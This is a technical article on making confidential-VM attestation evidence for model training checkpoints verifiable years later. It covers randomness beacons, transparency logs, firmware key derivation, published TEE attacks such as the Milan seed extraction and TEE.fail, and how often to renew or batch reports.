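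A recent log head also works if the log is busy, because other people's entries make it unpredictable. The software should hash the whole head, including the log's signature, because a developer who writes most of the entries in a quiet log might be able to compute the unsigned part in advance.

Using one log for both bounds also establishes the order of events, even if the log's clock is wrong. If the evidence contains a head covering 5,000,000 entries and later becomes entry 5,000,200, the VM produced it after the log reached 5,000,000 entries and before entry 5,000,200 was added.

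The VM receives random values through the host, and its entries reach the log the same way. A hostile host can delay both, but this only moves the bounds further apart. A later verifier can therefore use a version of the freshness test that doesn't involve its own clock:

> time of the log entry − time of the random value < threshold

If the developer's evidence fails this test, the verifier should treat the checkpoint as undated.

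### Checkpoint 300 under each design

Times here are in hours and minutes from the start of the job, so checkpoint 300 falls at 300:00. The software takes two minutes to hash the checkpoint, then at 300:02 fetches a random value that drand has just published. Fetching the value before hashing would widen the gap between the bounds on the signing time by two minutes for no benefit.

With a report per checkpoint, the value goes into the document's existing nonce field. With one attested key, the signed message needs an extra field for it:

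> M₃₀₀ = (label, R, s₃₀₀, d₃₀₀, N₃₀₀, H(S₂₉₉))

A public log had recorded a hash of the finished evidence by 300:05. The relaunched VM followed the same procedure for its signing key. The key's attestation report contains a random value from 288:10, and the log entry is from 288:15.

| Kept with the evidence | One attested key | A report per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Random value and log entry | Signature between 300:02 and 300:05; latest hardware report between 288:10 and 288:15 | Hardware report between 300:02 and 300:05 |
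| Random value only | Signature at any time after 300:02 | Hardware report at any time after 300:02 |
| Log entry only | Signature at any time before 300:05 | Hardware report at any time before 300:05 |
| Neither | No bounds | No bounds |

With both bounds, the two designs date the checkpoint equally well, but the latest hardware report is nearly 12 hours older with an attested key.

From a genuine report with neither value, the later verifier can conclude only that it is no older than the firmware version it lists and no newer than the day the verifier received it. Those dates might be three years apart.

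The log entry provides nearly all the protection against a stolen signing key. Old random values stay public, so a thief can copy the value from 300:02 into a forged message two years later, but can't add that message to the log at 300:05. Checking the log also exposes an intruder who takes over the VM on day 20 and requests a report on a false version of checkpoint 295. The random value prevents an intruder from preparing evidence for later checkpoints in advance, just as the customer's hourly nonces would.

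If the log is down at 300:05, the links between checkpoints still bound the time of checkpoint 300. The evidence for checkpoint 301 contains a hash of the evidence for checkpoint 300, so a log entry for checkpoint 301 at 301:05 shows that the evidence for checkpoint 300 existed by then. The evidence for checkpoint 300 in turn contains a hash of the evidence for checkpoint 299, which includes a random value from 299:02, so it must have been created after 299:02. These bounds depend only on the hash function, so they hold even if the training software is dishonest. But if the developer logs nothing until the end of the job, the latest possible time for checkpoint 300 becomes 720:05, 420 hours after 300:05.

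The log can also reveal conflicting versions of a run. If each entry lists the run identifier and step number in plaintext, anyone who searches the log can spot two different entries for the same step, such as step 300. However, competitors can then also follow the job's schedule.

### Two IETF drafts from 2026

*Epoch Markers*, a working draft from July 2026, would standardize the values that a distributor, called an Epoch Bell in the draft, sends out. The markers can be timestamps, random-looking values, counters or lists of values for later use, and a VM can use one in place of a nonce. The Epoch Bell can broadcast them, send them to subscribers or answer individual requests.

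Not all of these would help with checkpoints:

- **Counters and plain timestamps** are predictable, so putting only the number in the evidence gives no "not before" bound. The software should hash the whole marker together with the Epoch Bell's signature.
- **RFC 3161 tokens** in this draft always contain a hash of the fixed text "EPOCH_BELL". They show when the service obtained the token, but they can't show that a particular checkpoint existed by then.
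- **Epoclets** are 44 to 64 bytes long, so they fit in the report data. Even the shortest leaves only 20 bytes, too few for a checkpoint digest. They also use a secret key that a group of verification servers shares, and a later verifier with that key could forge epoclets as well as check them.

Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues warn that if an epoch is too long, a machine can produce good evidence while in a good state and release it later. If the epoch is too short, verifiers will reject evidence from distant machines as stale. For checkpoints, making a log entry promptly limits how long a developer can hold evidence back.

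The other draft could help a builder who uses one attested key. The VM can ask a certificate authority for a certificate on its signing key and include its attestation report in the request. In *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (2026), Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues describe how the VM first asks the authority for a nonce, which must be random, unique and 8 to 64 bytes long. The authority can give the nonce an expiry time in seconds. On SEV-SNP, the software would put a hash of the nonce and the public key in the report data.

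The authority's certificate would show that the key existed at the time of issue. It wouldn't contain the nonce, according to the May 2026 draft of *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*. A later verifier would have to trust that the authority checked the nonce, unless the developer kept a record of the exchange.

The May version also illustrates the point about old information. A new nonce forces the device to produce a new signature, but the measurement of its bootloader changes only when someone updates the bootloader. The October version keeps the rule but omits the example. It also changes the meaning of an empty nonce from "the authority couldn't supply one" to "the authority doesn't require proof of freshness." A device that follows the October version could therefore mistake an empty nonce that signals a failure under the May version for permission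 to skip the check.

### A verifier that never compared the nonce

A nonce is useless if the verifier doesn't compare it with the expected value. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports this mistake in Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that serves as a reference implementation of the RFC 9334 architecture.

Veraison issues a new nonce for each verification session. Sokolov tested Veraison with a software TPM, which put the nonce into its quote, a signed statement of its register values. Veraison's code for these quotes checked the signature and compared the registers with the expected values, but it never compared the quote's nonce with the session's. Anyone who captured one good quote could submit it again in a later session and pass, even if the machine had changed since.

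The mistake was easy to miss because Veraison copied the session's nonce into its final result, which made it look as if the nonce had been checked. Sokolov read the source code and found the same omission in Veraison's other TPM scheme. The three schemes he examined for other platforms, including the one for SEV-SNP, do compare the nonce.

His fix consists of a one-line patch that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine and a short policy that rejects the quote if that nonce differs from the session's. The policy also has to convert between two text encodings of the same bytes, or it would reject good quotes. When Sokolov then submitted one quote twice, Veraison accepted it in the session it was made for and rejected it in a new one.

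He reported the problem to the project in June 2026. In July a contributor proposed a patch that passes the nonce along and adds tests for replayed quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The patch doesn't include the policy that makes the comparison, so an operator who installs it should check that their own policy makes it.

The finding matters for confidential VMs because some builders will use a virtual TPM. Both checkpoint designs require control over the report data. According to documentation from the security company enclaive, AWS and Google Cloud let users supply that data, but Azure does not. A builder without that access would probably need quotes from a virtual TPM, and a verifier for those quotes could have the same gap.

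Archived checkpoints can also fail in the opposite way. Veraison's SEV-SNP scheme compares the report data with the nonce of the current session. The report for checkpoint 300 contains a hash of a two-year-old document instead, so a verifier that works like this would presumably reject it even though it is genuine. A verifier for old checkpoints needs a different procedure:

1. Check the evidence against the checkpoint's own document or signed message, as usual for the design that the job used.
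2. Check the random value in the document or message against the public record and note when it appeared.
3. Check the proof that the log contains the evidence, and note the time of the first log head that covers it.
4. Reject the evidence if the two times are too far apart or fall outside the job.

Sokolov's replay test is a good model for testing such a verifier. The tester can take valid evidence for checkpoint 300, replace its log proof with the one for checkpoint 299, and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

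## Judging old evidence after firmware updates and broken attestation keys

A log entry shows that the evidence for checkpoint 300 existed by 300:05. Two years later, a certificate may have expired, AMD may have declared the firmware vulnerable, or somebody may have extracted the chip's attestation key. A verifier can usually deal with expiry by checking that the certificate was valid on the date of the log entry. A firmware flaw is more serious because the machine had it during the job, even if nobody knew.

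### Expired certificates

AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated VMs that Amazon's own hypervisor attests to. Gonzalez, in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, explains that each attestation document contains a timestamp and the certificate for the key that signed it. The certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it. If the 30-day job had produced a Nitro document for each checkpoint, a verifier who checked the certificates against today's date would reject all 720.

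Ignoring the dates would be a mistake too. AWS vouches for the key for only three hours, and someone who obtained an old key could sign a document today and give it a timestamp from two years ago. As with Sigstore's ten-minute certificates, the verifier should take the date from a log entry and check that the certificate was valid then. For checkpoint 300, 300:05 has to fall within the certificate's three hours. Gonzalez's sample code turns off date checks while validating the certificate chain, and Gonzalez tells readers to check expiry as well. OpenSSL, which the sample uses, can check a chain as of any date the caller supplies.

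With one attested key, Nitro would produce only two documents, one for each VM start. The relaunched VM's certificate would expire before hour 292, at least eight hours before the software would sign checkpoint 300. That is acceptable if the certificate was valid when Nitro signed the document, but the verifier's software has to allow for it.

AMD's certificates last much longer. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets a lifetime of seven years for each chip's certificate and 25 years for the root and intermediate certificates, so none would expire within two years of the job. AMD's server creates chip certificates on request instead of storing them, so a verifier who arrives after eight years can get a new one, as long as AMD still runs the service.

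A new certificate's validity starts one day before the request, so a certificate downloaded today will appear not to be valid yet if the verifier checks it against the date of a two-year-old log entry. The verifier should check a newly issued certificate against today's date and an archived one against the date of the log entry. The certificate's dates aren't evidence of when the firmware signed the report. AMD even designed its certificate service so that customers could fetch certificates for firmware versions it hadn't released yet.

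On Intel TDX the verifier also needs Intel's signed list of which firmware versions are up to date. In the Intel forum post *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, jun_kimura_dc noted that the list's signing certificate was about to expire, seven years after it became valid. A developer who archives TDX quotes should archive the list with them.

AMD publishes a revocation list for each processor family but seems unable to revoke one chip's certificate without revoking the whole family's. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. The certificates do contain chip identifiers, so a verifier who learns that a particular chip is compromised should add its identifier to a separate list.

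### One attestation key for each firmware version

Before SEV-SNP, an AMD server chip had a single attestation key that never changed. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed that a malicious cloud provider could use extracted keys to get around SEV's protection completely. AMD had already fixed the firmware flaws involved, but the chips still accepted the old firmware, so the fix didn't prevent the attack.

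Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, reconstructed how the first SEV-SNP chips derive a different attestation key for each TCB version. Each component of the TCB has a version number from 0 to 255. For one component, starting from a root seed fused into the chip:

> chain₂₅₅ = root seed
>
> chainᵥ₋₁ = H(chainᵥ)
>
> secretᵥ = H(zeros, chainᵥ)

Code built permanently into the chip does this hashing at startup, then blocks access to the root seed. If the next component is at version 4, the code passes on chain₃ and secret₄, which is used to derive the attestation key for version 4.

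An attacker who takes over version 4 wants secret₅, so that forged reports appear to come from fixed firmware. Computing secret₅ requires chain₅, and getting from chain₃ to chain₅ means reversing the hash function, which nobody can do in practice. The attacker can easily get the secrets for older versions by computing secret₃ directly from chain₃, hashing chain₃ to get chain₂, and continuing down to version 0. AMD wants firmware to be able to compute older secrets, because new firmware has to sign with the old key until the host raises the reported TCB version.

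An attacker who controls the firmware gets the chain value as well as the finished attestation key, and can compute every older key from the chain value. General descriptions sometimes leave this out. Asad and colleagues write that knowing the attestation key for one TCB version doesn't let an attacker compute the key for any other. That is true if the attacker has only the finished key, because the step with the zeros separates it from the chain.

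The bootloader, the SEV firmware and the CPU microcode each have their own chain, and the secret from one component is the starting point for the next. An attacker who takes over an old bootloader can therefore sign reports that list any version of the SEV firmware and microcode, but only that bootloader version or a lower one. A verifier should set a minimum version for each component, so that a report with the newest microcode and a flawed bootloader fails.

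Cloud providers that use their own attestation key face a wider risk. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a seed that is unique to a provider and a processor family, from which AMD derives a similar chain. Because chips share this seed, anyone who extracted it could forge reports for all of the provider's machines in that family.

### When AMD declares a version vulnerable

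A verifier should check that certificates were valid on the log date but judge firmware by what is known today. A report that met every requirement at hour 300 may list a firmware version with a flaw that researchers found a year later.

How much this matters depends on what the flaw allows. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, lets privileged software on the host recover data from a confidential VM. Other flaws let the host change the VM as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in April 2026 that gives a malicious host full read and write access to a VM's memory and lets it forge reports. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes a related attack with the same results. Neither attack requires physical access.

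In the 30-day job, the host updated the firmware from version A to version B just after checkpoint 300, and the new attestation key came into use between checkpoints 301 and 302. Suppose the first VM also ran on version A, and someone discovers a flaw in A after the job.

| What the flaw in A allows | One attested key | A report per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the VM's data | A thief may have the signing key, so any signature without a log date is in doubt | There is no signing key to steal, so the reports keep most of their value |
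| Changing the VM's memory | All 720 checkpoints are in doubt, because both VMs launched on A | Same |
| Extracting the attestation key for A | A forger can make new startup reports, and with them signatures for all 720 checkpoints | A forger can make reports for checkpoints 1 to 301, but not for the 419 that version B's key signed |

Hourly reports protect more than the last row shows, because each document contains a hash of the previous evidence. A report signed with B's key therefore commits to the whole earlier history. A forger with A's key could fake a run that stayed on version A, but a verifier who requires B would reject it.

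With one attested key, A's key signed both startup reports, and nothing from the hardware refers to version B. The builder could fix this by having the software request another report after each firmware update, with the hash of the latest signed message in the report data. In the example, this would add one report to the two at startup.

An attestation report can also show whether a machine had a fix through fields other than the TCB version and the mitigation vectors. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a bulletin about a physical attack on the AMD Secure Processor, includes a bit in the report's platform information in its table of fixed firmware from December 2025. For an earlier flaw in how CPUs check microcode, AMD says a VM can use its attestation report to confirm that the host has enabled the fix. New flaws keep appearing. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed another one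 that might let a host administrator run code on the AMD Secure Processor.

### The root seed of EPYC Milan

The versioned keys protect newer firmware only while the root seed stays secret. In May 2026 Shen and Qin reported extracting the seed, using only software, from an EPYC 7413, a server processor from the Milan family, which was the first to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard, and a developer that owns its servers has both.

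The root seed is also the chain value for version 255, so anyone who has it can derive the chain value for every other version. Shen and Qin can therefore forge reports for any firmware version, including ones that AMD hasn't released. Requiring recent firmware on a Milan chip doesn't help a verifier, because the forger can write any version number into the report and sign it with the matching key.

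The attack first runs the researchers' own code on the AMD Secure Processor, then uses that access to get the seed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reported the second step in April 2026. AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the second step depends on the first.

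AMD is right that the first step alone does limited damage, since it yields only the secrets for the lowest bootloader version. But Milan lets a host reinstall the old bootloader, so even after an update the attacker can go back to it and take the second step. An extracted seed also keeps working whatever firmware the machine runs later.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan and found that the next two processor generations have an extra check that blocks its first step. AMD uses a separate root key for most families, so a verifier can stop trusting reports from Milan chips without rejecting those from newer ones.

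### A forger can make either kind of evidence

Suppose the developer extracts the root seed of a Milan server a year after the job and wants to pass off a different model as checkpoint 720. With one attested key, the forgery takes these steps:

1. Create a new signing key on a laptop.
2. Write two startup reports that contain its hash, one for each VM, and sign them with the attestation key.
3. Sign 720 false messages with the new signing key.

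With a report per checkpoint, the developer writes 720 false documents and signs a report over each. The work takes seconds in either case because it involves no hypervisor or rate limit. The developer also chooses every field, so the launch measurement can match the image the customer approved, the report IDs can change at the crash, and the TCB versions can show the update at hour 300.

Fresh reports don't help here because they all depend on the key that the forger has. Destroying the original signing key doesn't help either, because the forger never needs it. If the builder had sealed the signing key to disk, the forger could probably use the extracted seed to decrypt it, since the firmware can derive the sealing key from the attestation key.

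The forger can't change records that other people hold, such as log entries and the evidence the customer received during the job. The forger also needs the seed of the particular chip the reports identify. If the customer recorded the chip identifier on day 1 and that machine belongs to a cloud provider, breaking another Milan server would not help the forger. Rerunning an hour of the training would also still work as a check.

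### TEE.fail and the GPUs

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, reported a physical attack on newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that costs under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With such a key they could sign any TDX quote without using a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one forged quote with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

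Training jobs are also exposed because the evidence for the GPUs depends on the confidential VM that controls them. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and passed the check while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection. In the 30-day job, a developer could do the same with eight genuine GPU reports from another server. The reports would verify, but they would not describe the GPUs that did the training. A forged AMD report should make the same substitution possible.

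On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside a confidential VM, but they didn't report extracting AMD's attestation key. The choice of design matters here because signing checkpoints with one attested key relies on the kind of key they extracted, while requesting a fresh report for each checkpoint doesn't. The VM's message key is in the same memory, though, so fresh reports may not protect completely.

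Neither manufacturer plans a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so affected machines will remain vulnerable.

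In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described a second physical attack in *DDRop*. They forged TDX attestation reports with a small device that works at the memory's full speed. The attack can also interfere with VMs on AMD machines.

A verifier now has to consider a machine's location as much as its firmware version. A developer with its own servers can attach a device to their memory at any time, while one that rents a VM from a large cloud provider has little chance of doing so. The Ritual essay describes a planned Intel scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a machine's operator signs a statement that it controls the machine. If someone compromises the machine, a factory reset gives it a new identity and invalidates the old statements. To check an archived checkpoint, a verifier would need the statement from the time of the job and a log entry for that statement.

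### What a log entry from before the break is worth

The log entry for checkpoint 300 rules out forgery by anyone who learned of an attack after 300:05. But if the flaw already existed during the job, the developer might have found it first and forged the evidence then.

A verifier can put a rough number on this. Let q be the chance that a dishonest developer could have forged the evidence by the log date. An honest developer always has valid evidence, so seeing it changes the odds like this:

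> odds that the developer is honest, after = odds before ÷ q

As an illustration, suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is dishonest, which is odds of 9 to 1 in favor of honesty.

| q | Odds that the developer is honest | Remaining chance of a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90 to 1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 18 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 9 to 1 | 10% |

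The evidence in the last row is worthless because any dishonest developer could have produced it. A Milan report with no log date is now nearly worthless too, because Shen and Qin have published their code.

If a report has a log date, q depends on who controlled the machine. For a Milan report that a developer logged in 2024, q is small if the job ran in a large cloud, because the developer controlled neither the host nor the hardware. If the developer owned the server, q is higher, because other researchers had already extracted the seeds of Milan chips by a physical attack in 2021, as Shen and Qin recount. AMD also disclosed the flaw behind the first software step that year, though without technical details. For a developer with its own servers, the break therefore dates from 2021, and it became easier in May 2026.

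The change is sharper for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. A contractor would have been unlikely to build its own version before October 2025, so DDR5 evidence logged before then is still strong if the possible attacker is an ordinary contractor. It is weaker if the possible attacker is a government or a very well-funded company.

The two designs need different log entries to guard against a later break. With one attested key, logging the two startup reports is enough to stop someone who later steals the attestation key from introducing a new signing key. A forger then needs the original signing key, so destroying it at the end of the job is useful again. With a report per checkpoint, an entry for the last report covers all 720 through the chain of hashes, but the developer must make that entry before anyone breaks the hardware.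 If the job stops unexpectedly, the reports since the last entry have no such protection.

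## Renewal schedules and batching between the two designs

The example job requests two hardware reports with one attested key and about 720 with a report per checkpoint. A builder can also choose a number in between. The example job hardly needs to, because one report an hour adds so little overhead. A compromise may be more useful for jobs that write thousands of files an hour, run on a host that tightly limits requests, or have a verifier who pays a fee to check each report.

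### Attesting the same key again

The smallest change to one attested key is to request new reports on the same key at regular intervals:

1. Create the key and request the startup report as before.
2. Write the renewal interval into the job description behind the run identifier.
3. At each renewal, hash together the public key, the run identifier, the latest signed message and a new random value. Put the result in the report data and request a report.
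4. Continue signing with the same key.

The renewal interval belongs in the job description because someone with only a stolen key can't produce renewals, and a verifier who knows the interval will notice that they are missing.

Each renewal refreshes the TCB version and the mitigation fields. It also locks in the history up to that point, because every signed message contains a hash of the previous one. Someone who steals the key at hour 100 can't replace a checkpoint from before the last renewal without contradicting a hardware report.

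*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents out machines from anonymous providers. Each machine attests again about every 72 minutes, because a report from boot can go stale. A validator sends a nonce, and the VM collects a report on its GPUs and binds it to a new TDX quote through the report data. At that rate, the 30-day job would need about 600 renewals. Over the same period, refreshing the evidence for eight GPUs every four hours would take 1,440 GPU reports, a quarter of the number for hourly refreshes.

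There is no agreed interval between attestations. *ESAU* (2026), an attestation protocol for networks of small connected devices, notes that earlier studies give no practical standard and settles on 30 minutes to an hour. Keylime, an attestation framework based on TPMs, checks machines every two seconds by default.

A serious weakness of renewal is that it keeps a leaked key usable. Suppose a verifier accepts a signature only when a report less than four hours old covers the key. The VM renews its report at hour 100, and an intruder copies the key at hour 101 and leaves. Without another renewal, the copy would stop being useful at hour 104. But the VM requests its next report on schedule, and the report is genuine, so the verifier accepts the intruder's signatures for four more hours. This repeats until the VM shuts down.

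### How many checkpoints rest on an old report

Suppose the software renews just before it signs every fourth checkpoint, counting from the VM's launch. The host updates the firmware from version A to version B just after checkpoint 300, as before. The latest report dates from checkpoint 300 and lists version A, so checkpoints 301, 302 and 303 rely on an outdated report. The software gets a new one just before it signs checkpoint 304.

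The table gives the same count for other intervals. The last two columns cover a platform change at any time in the job.

| Renewal | Hardware reports, including startup | Checkpoints on an old report after the update at hour 300 | Average for a change at a random time | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 722 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every 4 hours | 182 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Every 24 hours | 32 | 11 | 11.5 | 23 |
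| Never | 2 | 420 | 188 | 432 |

Renewing the key daily instead of never removes most of the exposure and requires 30 extra attestation reports. Shortening the renewal interval from four hours to one reduces the exposure by an average of 1.5 checkpoints and requires 540 more reports, which take only about ten minutes in total.

In this example the old report does little harm, because it makes three checkpoints look less secure than they were. A report that makes checkpoints look more secure than they were is worse. With renewal every four hours, a host that switches firmware between renewals during a provisional update could produce 540 of the 720 checkpoints on older firmware than any report shows, unless the verifier checks the committed version. For honest updates, a verifier should judge each checkpoint by the lower of the versions in the reports just before and after it.

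The table counts only changes that an attestation report can show. If an intruder takes over the VM's kernel at hour 300, the launch measurement stays the same, so all 420 later checkpoints are in doubt, whether the software renews its attestation hourly or never.

*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) defines the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap in connected devices as the window between successive attestations in which malware can enter, act, and restore the original software before the next check. Shorter intervals help on these devices because each check measures the current software. In an SEV-SNP VM, an intruder doesn't have to restore the original software to pass the next check. On Intel TDX, however, a renewal can reveal files that the measured software recorded in a runtime register.

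### Replacing the key at each interval

Replacing the key takes the same number of reports as attesting the old one again:

1. Generate a new key pair in protected memory.
2. Request a report over the new public key, the training steps it may sign, the latest signed message and a new random value.
3. Overwrite the old private key.
4. Sign the next checkpoints with the new key.

The new report refreshes the same platform fields as a renewal and also limits a stolen key to the key's permitted steps. At the illustrative theft rate used earlier, replacing the key every four hours instead of daily cuts the expected number of exposed checkpoints from 1.7 to 0.3.

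For a training job, there is therefore little reason to re-attest a key instead of replacing it. An exception is a key that other parties have already recorded, for example in a certificate, because each new key would have to be registered too.

Taiko runs a rollup, which processes transactions outside a main blockchain and posts the results to it. Its SGX enclaves sign the results, and a program on the blockchain checks the signatures. To defend against side channels, the program makes each key expire and requires a new key with a new attestation. Another version, visible on the blockchain explorer Etherscan, replaces a key after every use and sets an expiry of six months. The documentation for Taiko's *SGXVerifier* gives an expiry of 365 days.

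The version on Etherscan also accepts each key only once. Otherwise an operator could keep a key from expiring by repeatedly registering the same old attestation. The random value in step 2 serves a similar purpose for checkpoints, since it shows that the VM requested the report after that value became public.

Some systems have to keep an old key for a while after replacing it. *Dstack* (2025), a framework for running software containers in TEEs, keeps its old root key for a transition period so that applications can re-encrypt their data under the new one. Checkpoint signing needs no overlap because the old public key still verifies old signatures after the software destroys the private key.

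Even replacing the signing key often doesn't stop an intruder who stays in the VM, and replacing it every hour takes as many attestation reports as generating one for each checkpoint.

### A four-hour window for blockchain sequencers

In *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs*, Cristiano, D'Antonio and colleagues (2025) chose a renewal interval for a different kind of program, a rollup sequencer. The sequencer decides the order of transactions, so a dishonest operator can profit by reordering or omitting them. The team ran the sequencer in an SGX enclave and wrote blockchain programs to check its quotes. The sequencer can't publish blocks without a valid quote on record.

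Each quote is valid for four hours. The sequencer regularly checks the quote's status and submits a new quote when the remaining validity drops below a threshold, such as 20%. At 20%, it renews after 3 hours and 12 minutes, leaving 48 minutes to retry if something fails.

Outsiders can also request an early renewal, within limits that prevent them from flooding the sequencer:

- Only approved addresses can make requests.
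- Requests must be some minimum time apart, such as 30 minutes.
- The requester puts up a bond, such as 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and loses it if the current quote still has half its validity left.
- The request must give a reason, such as suspicious activity or a configuration change, which goes on the public record.

Cristiano and colleagues describe a four-hour window as a good balance between security and fees, but they measured only the fees. One renewal used about 12.6 million gas, Ethereum's unit for charging for computation, and cost 0.19 ETH at the prices they observed. Renewing every 3 hours and 12 minutes would therefore cost about 1.4 ETH a day. They suggest a window of 8 to 12 hours to save money but did not test how much security this would give up, so the study offers little support for using four hours elsewhere.

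Puffer's *TEE Multi Prover* lets one attestation support many results during its validity period because checking a report on the blockchain costs about 3 million gas. These fees don't apply to training, where a checkpoint's verifier checks each report on an ordinary computer in milliseconds.

The other reason that doesn't carry over is that users depend on a sequencer running all the time. An expired quote has to stop it from publishing, so it renews early to avoid an outage. A training job has no such users, so if the host refuses a renewal, training can continue with a gap in the evidence. A four-hour expiry is also useless to a verifier who arrives two years later.

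Renewing early still makes sense because it leaves time to retry when the host is busy. Requests triggered by events could also help. For example, a customer could ask for a new report on the day AMD announces a flaw, with a 30-minute minimum between requests. The bond seems unnecessary when the customer and the developer already have a contract.

The sequencer design shares one weakness with renewal in a training VM. Cristiano and colleagues write that a compromised sequencer's attestation expires automatically, but an SGX quote measures the program as it was at launch, so an intruder who exploits a bug inside the enclave could probably keep renewing the attestation.

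### One report over a tree of checkpoints

Batching keeps the hardware report as the signature but uses one report for several checkpoints. For a batch of four, with Dᵢ as the document for checkpoint i:

> leafᵢ = H("leaf", Dᵢ)
>
> root = H("node", H("node", leaf₁, leaf₂), H("node", leaf₃, leaf₄))
>
> report data = SHA-512(label, R, first step, last step, root, nonce, hash of the previous batch's evidence)

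The words "leaf" and "node" keep a forger from presenting a value from the middle of the tree as a checkpoint. Someone who receives only checkpoint 3 also needs leaf₄ and the combined hash of leaf₁ and leaf₂ to recompute the root. In a daily batch of 24 checkpoints, each checkpoint needs at most five such hashes, or 160 bytes.

The chain of documents could serve the same purpose, since a report over the latest document covers all the earlier ones. But to check checkpoint 289 against a report made at checkpoint 312, a verifier would need the 23 documents in between, about 13 KB in total. *Pirateship* (2026), an append-only ledger for TEEs, combines the two methods. Its receipts contain a path through a hash tree and a stretch of hash chain no longer than the interval between signatures.

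*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* compared hardware attestation with signing by an attested key in a TDX VM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The software hashes each party's request and result into a leaf of a hash tree, and one hardware attestation covers the root. In a reading-comprehension task with two to six parties, Duddu and He found that hardware attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, while signing with an attested key added 0.003% to 0.005%. Signing was about 24 times faster, but both times were negligible compared with the time to run the model.

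The same system hashes the model's weights once, at startup, which took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each later statement reuses that digest and includes a new nonce from the verifier. The nonce shows that the statement is new, while the digest still describes the weights at startup. That is reasonable for a model that doesn't change, but training changes the weights constantly, so the software has to hash every checkpoint. It can still reuse the digest of a dataset that it keeps in protected memory.

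Unlike one attested key, a tree leaves no key for an intruder to steal, but its checkpoints have no evidence until the report is made. If the VM crashed just after checkpoint 287, a daily batch would leave checkpoints 265 to 287 without evidence, because the relaunched VM can't attest for the old one. An intruder who arrives during the day can also change the leaves still in memory, whereas hourly reports would already have recorded them. Sending each leaf to a public log as soon as it exists limits such changes.

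On Intel TDX, the software can instead extend a runtime register with each digest. This protects the digests recorded before an intrusion, even if the software requests only one quote a day, but a crash still clears the register.

A batch report describes the platform after the checkpoints it covers, so it can list a newer version than the one they ran on. After the update at hour 300, the report at checkpoint 312 lists version B, but checkpoints 289 to 300 ran on version A. Judging each checkpoint by the lower of the versions in the reports before and after it corrects this as well.

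*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) puts training logs into a hash tree and periodically writes the root to a blockchain. This exposes any later change to the logs, but the root alone, like a hash chain, isn't evidence of where they came from, so the hardware report is essential.

### Reports only for checkpoints to be released

Few people outside the company will ever check most of the checkpoints. The software can sign these with the attested key and request a hardware report only for a checkpoint that the developer may release:

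1. Sign every checkpoint with the key.
2. If a checkpoint is a release candidate, request a report over its document while the weights are still in protected memory.
3. Publish the report with the model.

*Kettle* (2026), a system for attesting software builds, produces a hardware attestation report for each build. The report data covers the build record and the requester's nonce, so the report serves as the signature and the VM needs no signing key.

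Requesting a fresh report for the released checkpoint protects its digest from someone who steals the signing key. But developers often choose a model after comparing many checkpoints, and a VM that has shut down can't request a report. If the VM is still running, it could reload an earlier checkpoint, such as checkpoint 650, from storage and check its signature before requesting a report, but the new report would then depend on the signing key. The builder should therefore decide in advance which checkpoints get reports. For example, requesting them for every 24th checkpoint and the last 24 would take 53 reports.

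The released model also depends on the signed checkpoints before it, especially checkpoint 288, which the relaunched VM loads after the crash.

Spoczynski and colleagues give similar advice for whole machine-learning pipelines. To limit the overhead of continuous attestation, they suggest full verification at critical stages, lighter checks in between, and more frequent hardware attestation during high-risk operations. A bank or hospital might verify throughout, while a research group might focus its checks on publication. They report no measurements of different attestation frequencies. For hourly checkpoints, the overhead is too small to justify skipping reports.

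The risky moments in a training job include startup, loading new data or code, and firmware updates. The software can't rely on the host to announce a firmware update, so it has to request a report to find out. It therefore needs to request reports on a fixed schedule, even if the builder adds reports for particular events.

### Choosing a schedule

Longer jobs span more firmware updates and give intruders more time. A verifier who arrives late has only the records that someone kept. All the choices below assume that the software chains its evidence and logs it promptly.

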